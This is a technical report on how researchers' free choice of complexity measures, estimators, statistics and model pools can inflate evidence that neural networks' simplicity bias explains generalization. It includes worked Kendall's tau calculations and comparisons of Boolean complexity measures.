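# Researcher degrees of freedom in choosing complexity measures for simplicity-bias claims

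## What a simplicity-bias claim says and where the researcher chooses

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Modern networks tend to have far more weights than examples, enough to memorize random labels. They mostly generalize, meaning they do well on new inputs, although classical learning theory would predict that they fail. One popular explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of a network to express functions of low complexity, either at random initialization or after training. If the rule behind the data is simple, a network with this tendency has a good chance of ending up near it.

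How well that explanation holds up depends on what "simple" means and how the researcher measures it. There are many measures of simplicity, and they do not always agree. A researcher who picks one after seeing which gives the best result will find more support than the evidence warrants.

### Three claims under one name

Authors use "simplicity bias" for at least three claims, sometimes within one paper.

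The *initialization claim* is that an untrained network with random weights computes simple functions far more often than a uniform random choice among all functions would. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, tested this on a network small enough to count individual functions, with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies spanned many orders of magnitude, and the frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which reflects how well a string compresses. This kind of evidence requires a random sample of weights and a complexity measure, but no training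 or test data.

The *training claim* is that training ends at simpler functions than the data require. Testing it requires data that a simple and a complex function fit equally well, and a way to tell which one the network learned. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each feature predicted the label perfectly by itself, but one separated the two classes with a single linear boundary and the others needed several linear pieces. Shuffling the simple feature's values across examples reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features left it essentially unchanged.

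The *explanation claim* is that simplicity is why networks generalize, and it does not follow from the training claim. Shah and colleagues also made a version of their data in which noise capped the simple feature at 95% accuracy while the complex features still allowed 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway, so the bias hurt their accuracy. Testing the explanation claim requires a comparison in which simplicity varies and other causes of good generalization do not. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier work, including Valle Pérez and colleagues', because nobody had been able to change the strength of the bias much, so some other property of the network could have caused the generalization. They found a type of network in which widening the spread of the random initial weights weakens the bias. They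 trained strongly and weakly biased versions on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no training errors, then tested them on the remaining 64. The weakly biased network did significantly worse on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones.

Widening the initial weights also moves the point from which SGD starts, so the intervention does not fully isolate the effect of the network's bias. Mingard and colleagues partly address this problem. Using only the untrained network's bias and the data, they predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be, and the prediction captured the main trends. Their results also show that "the network has a simplicity bias" is too imprecise to explain much. Even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, yet it still overfitted because complex functions are so much more numerous.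 The strongly biased network spread its total probability nearly evenly over complexity levels, so the common claim that random weights "mostly" give simple functions overstates the bias at initialization.

That claim may also be weak evidence about networks after training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image classifier from initial weights of many different scales. With SGD at a low learning rate (small steps), test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the starting scale, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training data. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, the spread was 4.3 points, and with a well-tuned SGD recipe it vanished. Das and colleagues did not measure complexity in this experiment, and a recipe that removes the effect of the starting scale may well produce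 simple functions for other reasons. But a researcher who has shown a bias at initialization still has to show that it persists under the training recipe in use.

Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why networks generalize at all, when almost every function that fits the training data would fail on new data, from the question of which of two working networks generalizes better. This distinction matters for interpreting nearly all the evidence on this topic, because simplicity could explain why networks generalize at all even if a simplicity measure is useless for ranking good networks.

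### Measures, pools and the uncomputable ideal

A complexity measure assigns a number to a trained network, or to the function it computes, and is meant to be lower for simpler ones. Function complexity is computed only from input-output behaviour, not the weights. A weight-based measure can change even when the function stays the same. For example, ReLU units pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, so multiplying the weights going into a unit by ten and dividing those going out by ten changes the sum of squared weights but none of the network's outputs. A result about a weight-based measure therefore needs further argument to support a claim about simple functions.

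Researchers usually try to predict the generalization gap, which is test error minus training error. A network with no errors on its training examples and 8% on fresh ones has a gap of 8 points. To see whether a measure tracks the gap, researchers need many networks, called the model pool. They usually get the pool from a hyperparameter sweep, in which they train many networks while systematically varying settings such as depth, width or learning rate. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, for example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer image classifier with every combination of three batch sizes, three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero). They trained each of the 27 configurations from three random starts and averaged the results.

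The ideal behind most function-complexity measures is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a typical string of a million coin flips has none much shorter than the string itself. No program can compute this length for every object. If one could, a small program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above a billion bits. That small program would then be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. So every study uses a substitute. Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv compression and remarked that there is "nothing fundamental" about it; the other measures they tried correlated with it but differed in which regularities they detected. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective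 on Simplicity Bias*, used prequential coding, which adds up the number of bits needed to encode each new batch of examples using predictions from the earlier ones. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists other measures, including how close to linear a network's decision boundary is, and proposes one based on frequencies.

### Freedom without bad faith

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, gave the name "researcher degrees of freedom" to the defensible choices in collecting and analysing data that a researcher can make after seeing results. A test at the conventional 5% significance level should give a false positive in only 5% of studies where no effect exists. To measure how these choices affect that rate, the paper simulated 15,000 samples of pure noise for each of several situations and counted how often at least one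 of the available analyses was significant.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or not | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all | 12.6% |
| All of these together | 60.7% |

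They also did it with live participants, and "showed" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates. In their account, this can happen without dishonesty, because the right choice is often ambiguous and researchers who want a result tend to conclude sincerely that the right choice is the one that produced it.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem can arise even if the researcher runs only one analysis. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices the researcher makes. In an analysis fixed in advance, φ does not depend on the data. In fishing, the researcher tries many values of φ and reports the best. The intermediate case is T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one had the data looked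 different. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when it concerns health care or the military. An effect among men only would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, and so would an effect among women only, since women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher runs whichever comparison the data suggest and truthfully reports running only one, but the false-positive rate still reflects all the comparisons that could have been run. Gelman points out in a 2018 post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, that choices in preparing the data count as much as choices in analysing it.

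Gelman and Loken also describe a mistake that is easy to make with complexity measures. A researcher with several reasonable measures may think that the one giving a significant result is probably the least noisy. The researcher may be right about that, but it is a mistake to draw the conclusion from that measure alone. In research on simplicity bias, this would mean reasoning that because a measure tracks generalization, it must be the one that captures simplicity, and therefore simplicity tracks generalization.

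They add, though, that multiplicity matters much less where effects are large, samples big and measurements precise. Some machine-learning experiments meet these conditions, but one with a pool of 27 networks probably doesn't. In a neighbouring field, *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) derived 3,072 analysis pipelines from nine decisions about one published dataset, and only six reproduced the original findings. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most empirical machine learning is presented as confirming hypotheses when it is really exploratory, and they too attribute this to a lack of awareness.

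### One study, from question to headline

Imagine a researcher who asks whether image classifiers that learn simpler functions generalize better.

1. She needs a *measure*. She wants function complexity and picks the compressed length of the labels that a network gives to a fixed list of images. She could as reasonably have counted how often small changes to an image flip its label.
2. She needs an *estimator*, the concrete procedure and settings: a compressor, a list of images and an order to put them in. Her first try uses the training images in shuffled order and gives almost the same number for every network, since each of them reproduces nearly all the training labels. She switches to test images, also shuffled, and sees a faint relation with the generalization gap. Another copy of the file groups the images by class; with that one the relation is strong, and she keeps it.
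3. For *normalization*, she divides each length by the compressed length of the same labels shuffled, so that lopsided use of the classes does not pass for simplicity. The relation tightens. Had it weakened she might have stayed with the raw lengths, which nobody would have questioned.
4. For the *models* she sweeps batch size, learning rate and weight decay. Depth and width stay fixed because large networks are expensive.
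5. *Exclusions*: three networks end below 99% training accuracy and lie far off the trend. She drops them, reasonably enough, as networks that never fitted the data. If they had been on the trend, she might never have checked their training accuracy.
6. Her *statistic* is at first Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, and it comes out middling. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to 1 that counts how often two rankings order a pair of networks the same way, comes out higher. Ranking is what she cares about, she decides.
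7. Then there is the *direction counted as support*. The correlation is positive, so simpler networks generalize better. Had it been negative, she could have cited Shah and colleagues and written about the harm that simplicity bias does.

The headline reads "Simplicity explains generalization in image classifiers". The researcher has not lied, but she tried alternatives for the estimator, the normalization and the statistic, and kept the better one each time. She tried only one option for the exclusions and the direction, but would have chosen differently had the data differed. A specification is one complete combination of such choices, and even two options at each of the seven steps make 128 specifications. The headline also presents a correlation across a couple of dozen networks as an explanation.

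Published work involves the same decisions, and careful authors disclose them. Zhang and colleagues measure the "effective degree" of a network by fitting polynomials to its output along lines between pairs of images. A network whose output needs higher-degree terms counts as more complex. They report the best correlation between effective degree and the generalization gap over a raw and a normalized version of the measure, and on the ImageNet photo collection also over three sizes of an output-compression step. They weight the polynomial coefficients by absolute value because this "performs best empirically" among the variants they tried. They also report the best result over several perturbation sizes for the rival measure, sharpness (how fast the training loss rises when one perturbs the weights), which is fair to the rival but inflates both correlations. Adding effective degree as a penalty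 during training raised a small image model's test accuracy from 87.8% to 90.8%. Picking the best correlation cannot produce a gain like that, although tuning the penalty involves choices of its own.

### What theory can settle

The imaginary researcher could have settled some of her choices beforehand. For example, she could have ruled out the class-grouped file. In that order, an accurate network outputs long runs of identical labels, which compress to almost nothing, and each test error breaks a run. Her measure was partly counting test errors, so it was almost certain to track generalization. She could also have ruled out the training images, because networks that agree on nearly every label get nearly the same score. Theory also restricts the measure itself. A measure that can change while the function stays the same is unsuitable for a claim about functions, unless somebody shows that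 the two change together in the networks being studied.

For the initialization claim theory goes quite far. Valle Pérez and colleagues start from a bound in algorithmic information theory,

$$P(x) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x)+b},$$

where P(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen input to some map gives output x. Here the input is a set of weights and the output is the function they produce. K̃ is an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on x. The bound fixes the direction in advance (more complex, less probable) and roughly the shape of the curve. It does not say which approximation to use. Nor is Kolmogorov complexity itself much help there, because its value shifts by a constant with the choice of programming language, and on a string of 128 bits that constant can swamp the differences of interest.

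The direction the explanation claim predicts depends on the data. Mingard and colleagues note that every learner does equally badly on average over all possible target functions, so a bias towards simplicity helps only to the extent that the target is simple. Marty and colleagues show mathematically that the direction also depends on the amount of data. If the unreliable cue is a simple shortcut, a learner that prefers simple solutions favours it until there are enough examples to justify something more complex. If the unreliable cues are complex, the same preference keeps the learner from using them only while examples are few. A researcher can use this to predict a direction if she states beforehand how complex the target is and how much data the networks see, but the theory can accommodate either direction if she states these afterwards.

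Theory offers little guidance on which compressor to use, how many images to feed it, how large a perturbation should be, which hyperparameters to sweep or how well a network must fit to stay in the pool. The research question helps a little in choosing the statistic, since someone who wants to pick the better of two networks needs a rank correlation more than a linear one. Researchers make the other choices by convention or by copying earlier work. Zhang and colleagues took their sweep for the 18-layer network from an earlier paper, so they did not choose it after seeing their own results. But this also left their pool with no variation in depth or width, for reasons unrelated to simplicity.

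## How choosing after seeing the results inflates support

The hypothetical researcher in the previous section kept the better option at several steps. How much this can raise a correlation depends on how much correlations vary by chance, which takes little arithmetic to work out for Kendall's tau. Calculations below without a named source were done for this report.

### How far Kendall's tau strays by luck

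Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Take a pool of n networks, each with a complexity score and a generalization gap. A pair of networks agrees if the one with the higher score also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller gap. If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where the denominator is the number of pairs. Here is a pool of four:

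| Network | Complexity score | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 points |
| B | 20 | 5 points |
| C | 30 | 4 points |
| D | 40 | 8 points |

Score and gap give the same order for five of the six pairs. The exception is B and C, where C has the higher score but the smaller gap. Tau is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Four networks are very weak evidence, even with a correlation this high. If the scores had nothing to do with the gaps, all 24 possible orders of the four gaps would be equally likely. One order gives a tau of 1 and three give 0.67, so a useless measure would reach at least 0.67 one time in six.

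For larger pools nobody needs to count orders. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*, gives the variance of tau when the two quantities are unrelated:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tau) = \frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}.$$

For 30 networks the variance is 130/7830, or about 0.0166, so the standard deviation is about 0.13. With more than about ten networks, the distribution is close to a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero. A useless measure therefore scores between −0.13 and 0.13 in about two thirds of pools of 30, and above 0.21 in one pool out of 20. The cutoff for a one-sided 5% test for a positive relation is therefore 0.21.

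Pools of this size occur. Zhang and colleagues' 27 configurations, for example, give a standard deviation of 0.14. The standard deviation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of networks, so halving it takes about four times as many.

### The best of 20 useless measures

Suppose the researcher computes 20 complexity measures on the same 30 networks, and none of them is related to the gap. Each has a 95% chance of staying below the cutoff. If we assume for now that their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 stay below it is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

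If she reports the highest tau, she should expect it to be about 0.24, because the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A reader who knew of only that measure would calculate a p-value of about 0.03.

Assuming the measures are independent overstates the inflation, because complexity measures overlap. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that theirs correlated with one another. We can treat each useless measure's tau as the sum of a part that all the measures share and a separate part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers all 20 taus together, so choosing among them gains nothing from it. If the taus correlate at ρ, the separate part accounts for 1 − ρ of the variance, and the expected gain from picking the best is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the measures were independent. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect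 Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) contains the same factor in a more general setting.

With ρ = 0.5, the expected best tau falls from 0.24 to 0.17, and the chance that at least one measure passes falls from 64% to 34%, still about seven times the nominal 5%. Here ρ is roughly the rank correlation between the two measures across the networks, so a researcher can estimate it from her own data.

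Any correction to a published result also has to account for the correlation between the candidate measures. In *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence*, an estimate corrected as though the candidates were independent has a larger average error than one corrected with their true correlation. Subtracting 0.24 from every best-of-20 result would overcorrect if the measures mostly duplicate each other.

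The inflation grows if a correlation of either sign can count as support. The imaginary researcher was ready to write about the harm of simplicity bias if her correlation came out negative. If she applies the 0.21 cutoff in both directions, each useless measure has a 10% chance of passing. With 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one passes is 88%, and the strongest correlation, ignoring its sign, averages 0.28. A two-sided test would move the cutoff to 0.25 and bring the chance back to 64%, which is still high because the test doesn't correct for trying 20 measures.

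### From 20 measures to 144 specifications

The measure is only one of the choices researchers make. With 8 measures, 3 estimators, 3 normalizations and 2 statistics, they can choose among 8 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 specifications.

The 144 specifications are far from independent. Two compressors run on the same list of labels will rank the networks in nearly the same order, and Pearson's correlation and Kendall's tau will give similar results unless there are outliers. If the specifications were independent, the best would have an expected tau of 0.34 even with no true correlation, and at least one would almost certainly pass the test. Suppose instead that the 18 versions of any one measure correlate at 0.9, versions of different measures correlate at 0.5, and both statistics are on the tau scale. Then the expected best tau is 0.19, about what nine or ten independent specifications would give.

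| What the researcher picks from (30 networks, no real relation) | Expected best tau | Chance that at least one passes at 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| One measure | 0 | 5% |
| 20 independent measures | 0.24 | 64% |
| 20 measures correlated at 0.5 | 0.17 | 34% |
| 20 independent measures, either sign counts | 0.28 | 88% |
| 144 independent specifications | 0.34 | 99.9% |
| 144 specifications, correlated at 0.9 within a measure and 0.5 between measures | 0.19 | 43% |

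With only one version of each of the 8 measures, the expected best would be 0.13, so the near-duplicates, which differ in estimator, normalization or statistic, account for almost a third of the 0.19.

The researcher also doesn't have to run all 144 combinations. If she tries the 8 measures, then the 2 other estimators on the best one, then the 2 other normalizations and the other statistic, she has computed 13 correlations. She may sincerely remember trying only a few things, but her expected best correlation is between 0.13 and 0.19.

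*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) gives a heuristic derivation for searches over many candidate models, in which the candidates are grouped into independent clusters. As the candidates within each cluster become copies of one another, the effective number of candidates falls only to the number of clusters. Eight independent complexity measures would therefore leave at least eight effective specifications, however similar the versions of each measure were.

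"Effective number" has no single definition. Geneticists, who test many neighbouring, correlated stretches of DNA, have devised several formulas for it. *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on the effective number of independent tests?* (2016) applies some of them to 1,000 tests that all correlate at 0.1. One gives 901 effective tests, another 917 and a third 995. But in *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a correlation of 0.1 caps the effective number at about ten, whether one runs 100 trials or 1,000.

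The genetics formulas estimate how many separate chances there are for a false positive, while the cap of ten concerns how much evidence many agreeing results add up to. Both issues arise with complexity measures. When versions of a measure are highly correlated, picking the best one is less likely to produce a false positive, but agreement among them is also weaker evidence. For example, a researcher may report, as a sign of robustness, that a correlation held in all 18 versions of her measure. If those versions correlate at 0.9, their agreement is worth about 1.1 independent results, by the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

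To make any of these corrections, a reader needs to know how many specifications the researcher could have ended up with and how closely they correlate. Papers seldom report even uncertainty estimates, which are simpler to provide. Trosten's *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* examined ten highly cited computer-vision papers from 2016 to 2020, and none reported uncertainty estimates or hypothesis tests. This is a small sample from a related kind of work, papers that propose new methods. The survey also left out cherry-picking of runs, metrics and baselines, because a reader can rarely detect it from the paper alone.

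### What a larger pool does not fix

All the inflation described so far comes from noise, and a large enough pool of models makes it negligible. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 image classifiers, one for every combination of three values of seven training settings. With n = 2,187, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.014. The best of 144 independent useless specifications would then average a tau of about 0.04, too small to present as an explanation of generalization.

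Yet a measure that records only a network's depth, and ranks networks of equal depth at random, reaches a tau of 0.362 in this pool, as Jiang and colleagues point out. That is about 25 standard deviations from zero, and it is not due to chance, because deeper networks did generalize better in their experiment. But the measure contains no information about simplicity beyond the number of layers, which the researcher set. Depth is a confound here, because it affects both the measure and the gap and so makes them move together, whether or not one influences the other. Learning rate, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and any other setting in the sweep can also be confounds.

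A researcher who picks the measure with the highest tau will then tend to pick the one that best shares the confound. For example, one measure in Jiang and colleagues' results multiplies together the sizes of each layer's weights, and another rescales that product to adjust for the number of layers. The two measures rank networks of the same depth identically, so their correlations with the gap are the same for changes in batch size, dropout, learning rate, optimizer, weight decay and width. When depth changes, the plain product has a correlation of −0.91 with the gap and the rescaled version +0.91. Over the whole pool, the plain product gets a tau of −0.30 and the rescaled version +0.42. A researcher choosing between them by overall tau would keep the rescaled version, and the entire improvement would come from the direction in which the score moves with depth. Neither measures function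 complexity, but a compressed length or any other function measure can move with depth in the same way.

More data makes this selection favor the more confounded measure more reliably. Suppose two measures are related to generalization only through depth, and their taus over an unlimited number of networks would be 0.30 and 0.15. If their sampling errors are independent, the more confounded measure will have the higher observed tau about four times in five with 30 networks, and almost always with 2,187.

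### Why the usual standard deviation misleads in a sweep

The variance formula holds when every possible order of the gaps is equally likely. That would be reasonable if each network were drawn independently from some population and its complexity score were unrelated to its gap. Networks from a grid are not independent. Jiang and colleagues' design has 729 networks at each of three depths, so any effect of depth on the gap is shared by all 729.

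With respect to depth, then, the grid is a sample of three. Three depths can be ordered in six ways, so a measure whose average value at each depth is arbitrary has a one-in-six chance of matching the order of the average generalization gaps. This chance is the same with 10 networks per depth as with 700, because training more networks makes the three averages more precise without adding a fourth depth. With eight such measures, if they are independent, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (5/6)^8, or 77%.

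Another kind of dependence can make the test useless. MathWorld, a mathematics reference site, describes a 2026 proof by Xie and Zhu about pairs of independent random walks, sequences in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. As the walks get longer, the variance of tau between them settles at about 0.108 (a standard deviation of 0.33), whereas the usual formula predicts that it shrinks to zero. The ordinary test therefore ends up declaring a relation almost every time, though none exists. A hyperparameter grid is not a random walk, and the size of the error will differ, but in both, neighbouring observations resemble one another. Treating each one as independent evidence greatly exaggerates how much has been observed.

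Repeating the experiment would not catch the problem if only the random seeds changed, which is the usual way to repeat an experiment in machine learning. The seeds determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Jiang and colleagues ran their whole sweep five times, and the correlation between depth alone and the gap had an average strength of 0.3605, with a standard deviation of 0.0046 across the runs. This result replicated closely even though it involved no complexity measure, because every run used the same three depths and depth had the same effect each time. Agreement across seeds is therefore good evidence that a correlation is not due to luck, but it gives no evidence against a confound.

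Testing on a different dataset may not help either. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the sweep on photographs of house numbers, depth alone had a correlation of strength 0.62, compared with 0.36 on the original images. A researcher whose measure tracked depth would have seen her result get stronger on the second dataset.

Rerunning the entire search, including the choice of specification, does not help either. *The random analyst* (2026) studies what happens when someone repeats a complete search-and-report procedure on independent data, including cases where the conclusion stays the same but the analysis behind it changes. With complexity measures, one run might favour one compressor and the next run another. If both compressed lengths vary with depth, both runs lead to the conclusion that simpler networks generalize better.

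It is also possible that depth improves generalization by making the learned functions simpler. The measure that follows depth would then capture the mechanism, and calling depth a confound would be a mistake. The overall tau is the same in both cases. To separate them, a researcher has to test whether the measure still predicts the generalization gap among networks with the same settings, as conditional-independence tests do.

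### Is picking the best measure just ordinary discovery?

A researcher could reply that people discover things by trying many candidates and keeping the one that works, and that she tried several complexity measures because nobody knew beforehand which one suits neural networks.

The reply is partly right about noise. Suppose one of 20 independent measures has a true tau of 0.4 and the other 19 are useless. With 30 networks, the real one scores highest about nine times in ten, so picking the best measure is a good way to find a strong one if it exists. But the procedure picks a winner even when all 20 measures are useless, and that winner typically has a tau of 0.24. A researcher whose winner has a tau of 0.3 therefore can't tell from that number alone whether the measure is useful. Luck is not a serious explanation for a tau of 0.7, though, because the best of 144 independent useless specifications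 would average only about 0.34. A search that finds 0.7 needs little correction.

*Preregistration*, a textbook chapter on experimental methods, treats exploration and confirmation as separate, legitimate activities, and says researchers should be honest about which one produced a result. If a paper presents a measure found by searching as a hypothesis and reports the search, readers can discount it accordingly, and the researcher can then test it on networks that weren't used to choose it. The chapter notes that splitting data this way reduces statistical power, but calls it the gold standard where data are plentiful, as they often are in machine learning.

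Confirming the chosen measure on fresh networks protects much less against confounds. Fresh networks from the same sweep have the same three depths, so a measure picked because it tracks depth will pass too. The new pool has to break the link between depth and the gap, for instance by holding depth fixed or by including kinds of network in which depth affects the gap differently. Otherwise the confirmation only shows that the correlation is real, which was already clear with 2,187 networks.

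Choosing a measure also doesn't inflate support when the choice doesn't depend on the generalization gap. A researcher might compare three compressors on artificial strings of known complexity, or look for the one whose scores change least with the order of the images, and settle on one before she computes any correlation with the gap. Her choice may still be poor, but because the gap did not influence it, luck in the gap cannot have inflated the result.

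An engineer who wants to predict which of many similar networks will generalize best may not care whether a measure works through simplicity or through depth, as long as it keeps predicting on new networks of the same kind. But a measure that predicts only by tracking depth does not support the claim that simplicity explains generalization, however well it predicts.

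## Choosing the measure of function complexity

Researchers can choose from about ten measures of function complexity, and some of them rank the same functions in opposite orders. The same experiment can therefore provide evidence for or against simplicity bias, depending on the measure. Even if a measure predicts the generalization gap, it supports a claim about simplicity only if it measures simplicity.

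### Measures that use the truth table

Most of the measures are easiest to understand on Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return one bit. A function's truth table lists its output for every input, with the inputs in numerical order. The table is a string of eight bits for a function with three input bits, and 128 bits for the seven-input functions that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied.

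Lempel-Ziv complexity treats repetition as simplicity. The algorithm goes through the table from left to right and cuts it into words, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. Valle Pérez and colleagues count the words forwards and backwards, and multiply the average by the logarithm of the table's length L:

$$K_{LZ} = \log_2(L)\cdot\frac{N_{\text{forwards}} + N_{\text{backwards}}}{2}.$$

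A repetitive table gives a few long words and so a low score. The algorithm does not detect some other kinds of order. For example, the digits of π get a high score, although a short program can print them.

Entropy depends only on the fraction p of ones in the table:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, however regular the pattern.

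A function's complexity can be measured by the size of the smallest Boolean expression that computes it, so a function with a short logical rule counts as simple. The expression is usually a list of AND terms joined by ORs, and software searches for the shortest such list. The computation required grows quickly with input length, and Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, could run the search only for inputs of up to ten bits.

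The main measure was sensitivity, under which a function is simple if small changes to the input rarely change the output. The sensitivity of a function at one input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own, and the average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. Dividing the average by the number of input bits gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. The critical sample ratio, a coarser related measure, is the fraction of inputs at which flipping at least one of the bits on its own changes the output.

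Four functions of three bits show how these definitions differ. AND returns 1 only if all three bits are 1. The copy function returns the first bit. Majority returns whichever value occurs more often, and parity returns 1 if the number of ones is odd.

| | AND | Copy | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth table | 00000001 | 00001111 | 00010111 | 01101001 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.54 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
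| Critical sample ratio | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| AND terms in smallest expression | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Lempel-Ziv words (average of both directions) | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over the eight inputs. For AND, all three flips change the output at 111 and one does at each of the three inputs with two ones, for an average of 6/8, or 0.75. For majority, two flips change the output at each of the six mixed inputs, which gives 12/8, or 1.5. For parity, every flip changes the output at every input, which gives 3. The expression for majority is "first and second, or first and third, or second and third", while parity needs a separate term for each of the four inputs with an odd number of ones.

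Every measure ranks AND as the simplest function or tied for simplest, and parity as the most complex or tied for most complex. The measures differ on the functions in between. Entropy is the same for copy, majority and parity. The critical sample ratio of copy equals that of parity and exceeds that of majority, because flipping the copied bit changes the output at every input. So a researcher comparing a network that learned to copy a bit with one that learned majority could report that either is simpler or that they are equally simple, depending on the measure.

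### Parity with more inputs

On three bits, parity is the most complex of the four functions by both compression and sensitivity. As the number of inputs grows, the two measures diverge. Each extra input doubles the table, and the second half of parity's table is always the first half with zeros and ones swapped, so 0110 becomes 01101001. These repeated blocks let the Lempel-Ziv algorithm use increasingly long words. Its word count rises by only two with each added input, reaching 13 for seven inputs and 19 for ten. A random table takes a little over 20 words for seven inputs and more than 100 for ten. By compression, then, parity is somewhat simple at seven inputs and very simple at ten.

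The parity function has maximum sensitivity because flipping any input bit changes its output, whereas for a typical random function a flip changes the output half the time. Its smallest expression as an OR of ANDs also has the most terms that any function can need, 64 for seven inputs.

Parity can reasonably be judged either simple or complex. A program for it takes only a few lines, since it just has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd. But someone who knows every input bit except one still knows nothing about the output. A further measure, which Valle Pérez and colleagues took from earlier work by Leonardo Franco, adds the fraction of one-bit flips that change the output to the fraction of two-bit flips that do. Parity scores 1 + 0 and a typical random function scores about 0.5 + 0.5, so this measure rates them as about equally complex.

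The interpretation of a result from Bhattamishra and colleagues depends on the complexity measure. They sampled ten million small LSTMs, networks that process their input one symbol at a time, with random weights and five-bit inputs. About one in 30,000 computed parity, whereas a random choice among all functions would pick it less than once in two billion tries. They found no parity in ten million random Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Random LSTMs therefore strongly favour a function that is maximally complex by sensitivity but simple by program length. Bhattamishra and colleagues use sensitivity and conclude that Transformers have the stronger bias towards simple functions.

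### Measures for networks that take images

Nobody can list an image classifier's output for every possible image, so measures for such networks have to sample the input space. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, evaluated networks with two inputs and random weights on a regular grid of points, which turns each network's function into a small grey picture. They then split the picture into sine waves of increasing frequency k and computed the average frequency, weighted by the coefficient f̃(k) of each wave:

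$$C_{\text{Fourier}} = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}.$$

The first version of the measure uses waves, and a function that varies slowly has a low score. A second version uses polynomials of increasing order instead, and a third applies Lempel-Ziv compression to the list of outputs.

The Fourier measure is closely related to sensitivity. Any Boolean function with outputs written as −1 and 1 is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of its inputs, with the parities serving as the waves. Its average sensitivity is exactly the sum, over all subsets, of the squared weight times the number of inputs in the subset. For majority, the three single inputs and the parity of all three each have a squared weight of 1/4, which gives 3 × 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5, as in the table. When a frequency measure and sensitivity agree on Boolean functions, part of the agreement follows from their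 definitions and doesn't count as independent confirmation.

Complexity measures for large image models usually track the output along a line between two images, as the effective degree of Zhang and colleagues does. An older measure of this kind adds up how much the output changes along the line. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* criticizes this measure because it cannot distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. For example, multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten leaves its decisions unchanged but makes the measure ten times larger.

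The paper's own definition starts from derivatives. For a function of one variable with highest derivative of order d, and with M_k the magnitude of the k-th derivative, complexity is

$$\frac{M_d}{\sum_{k=0}^{d} M_k}\cdot d.$$

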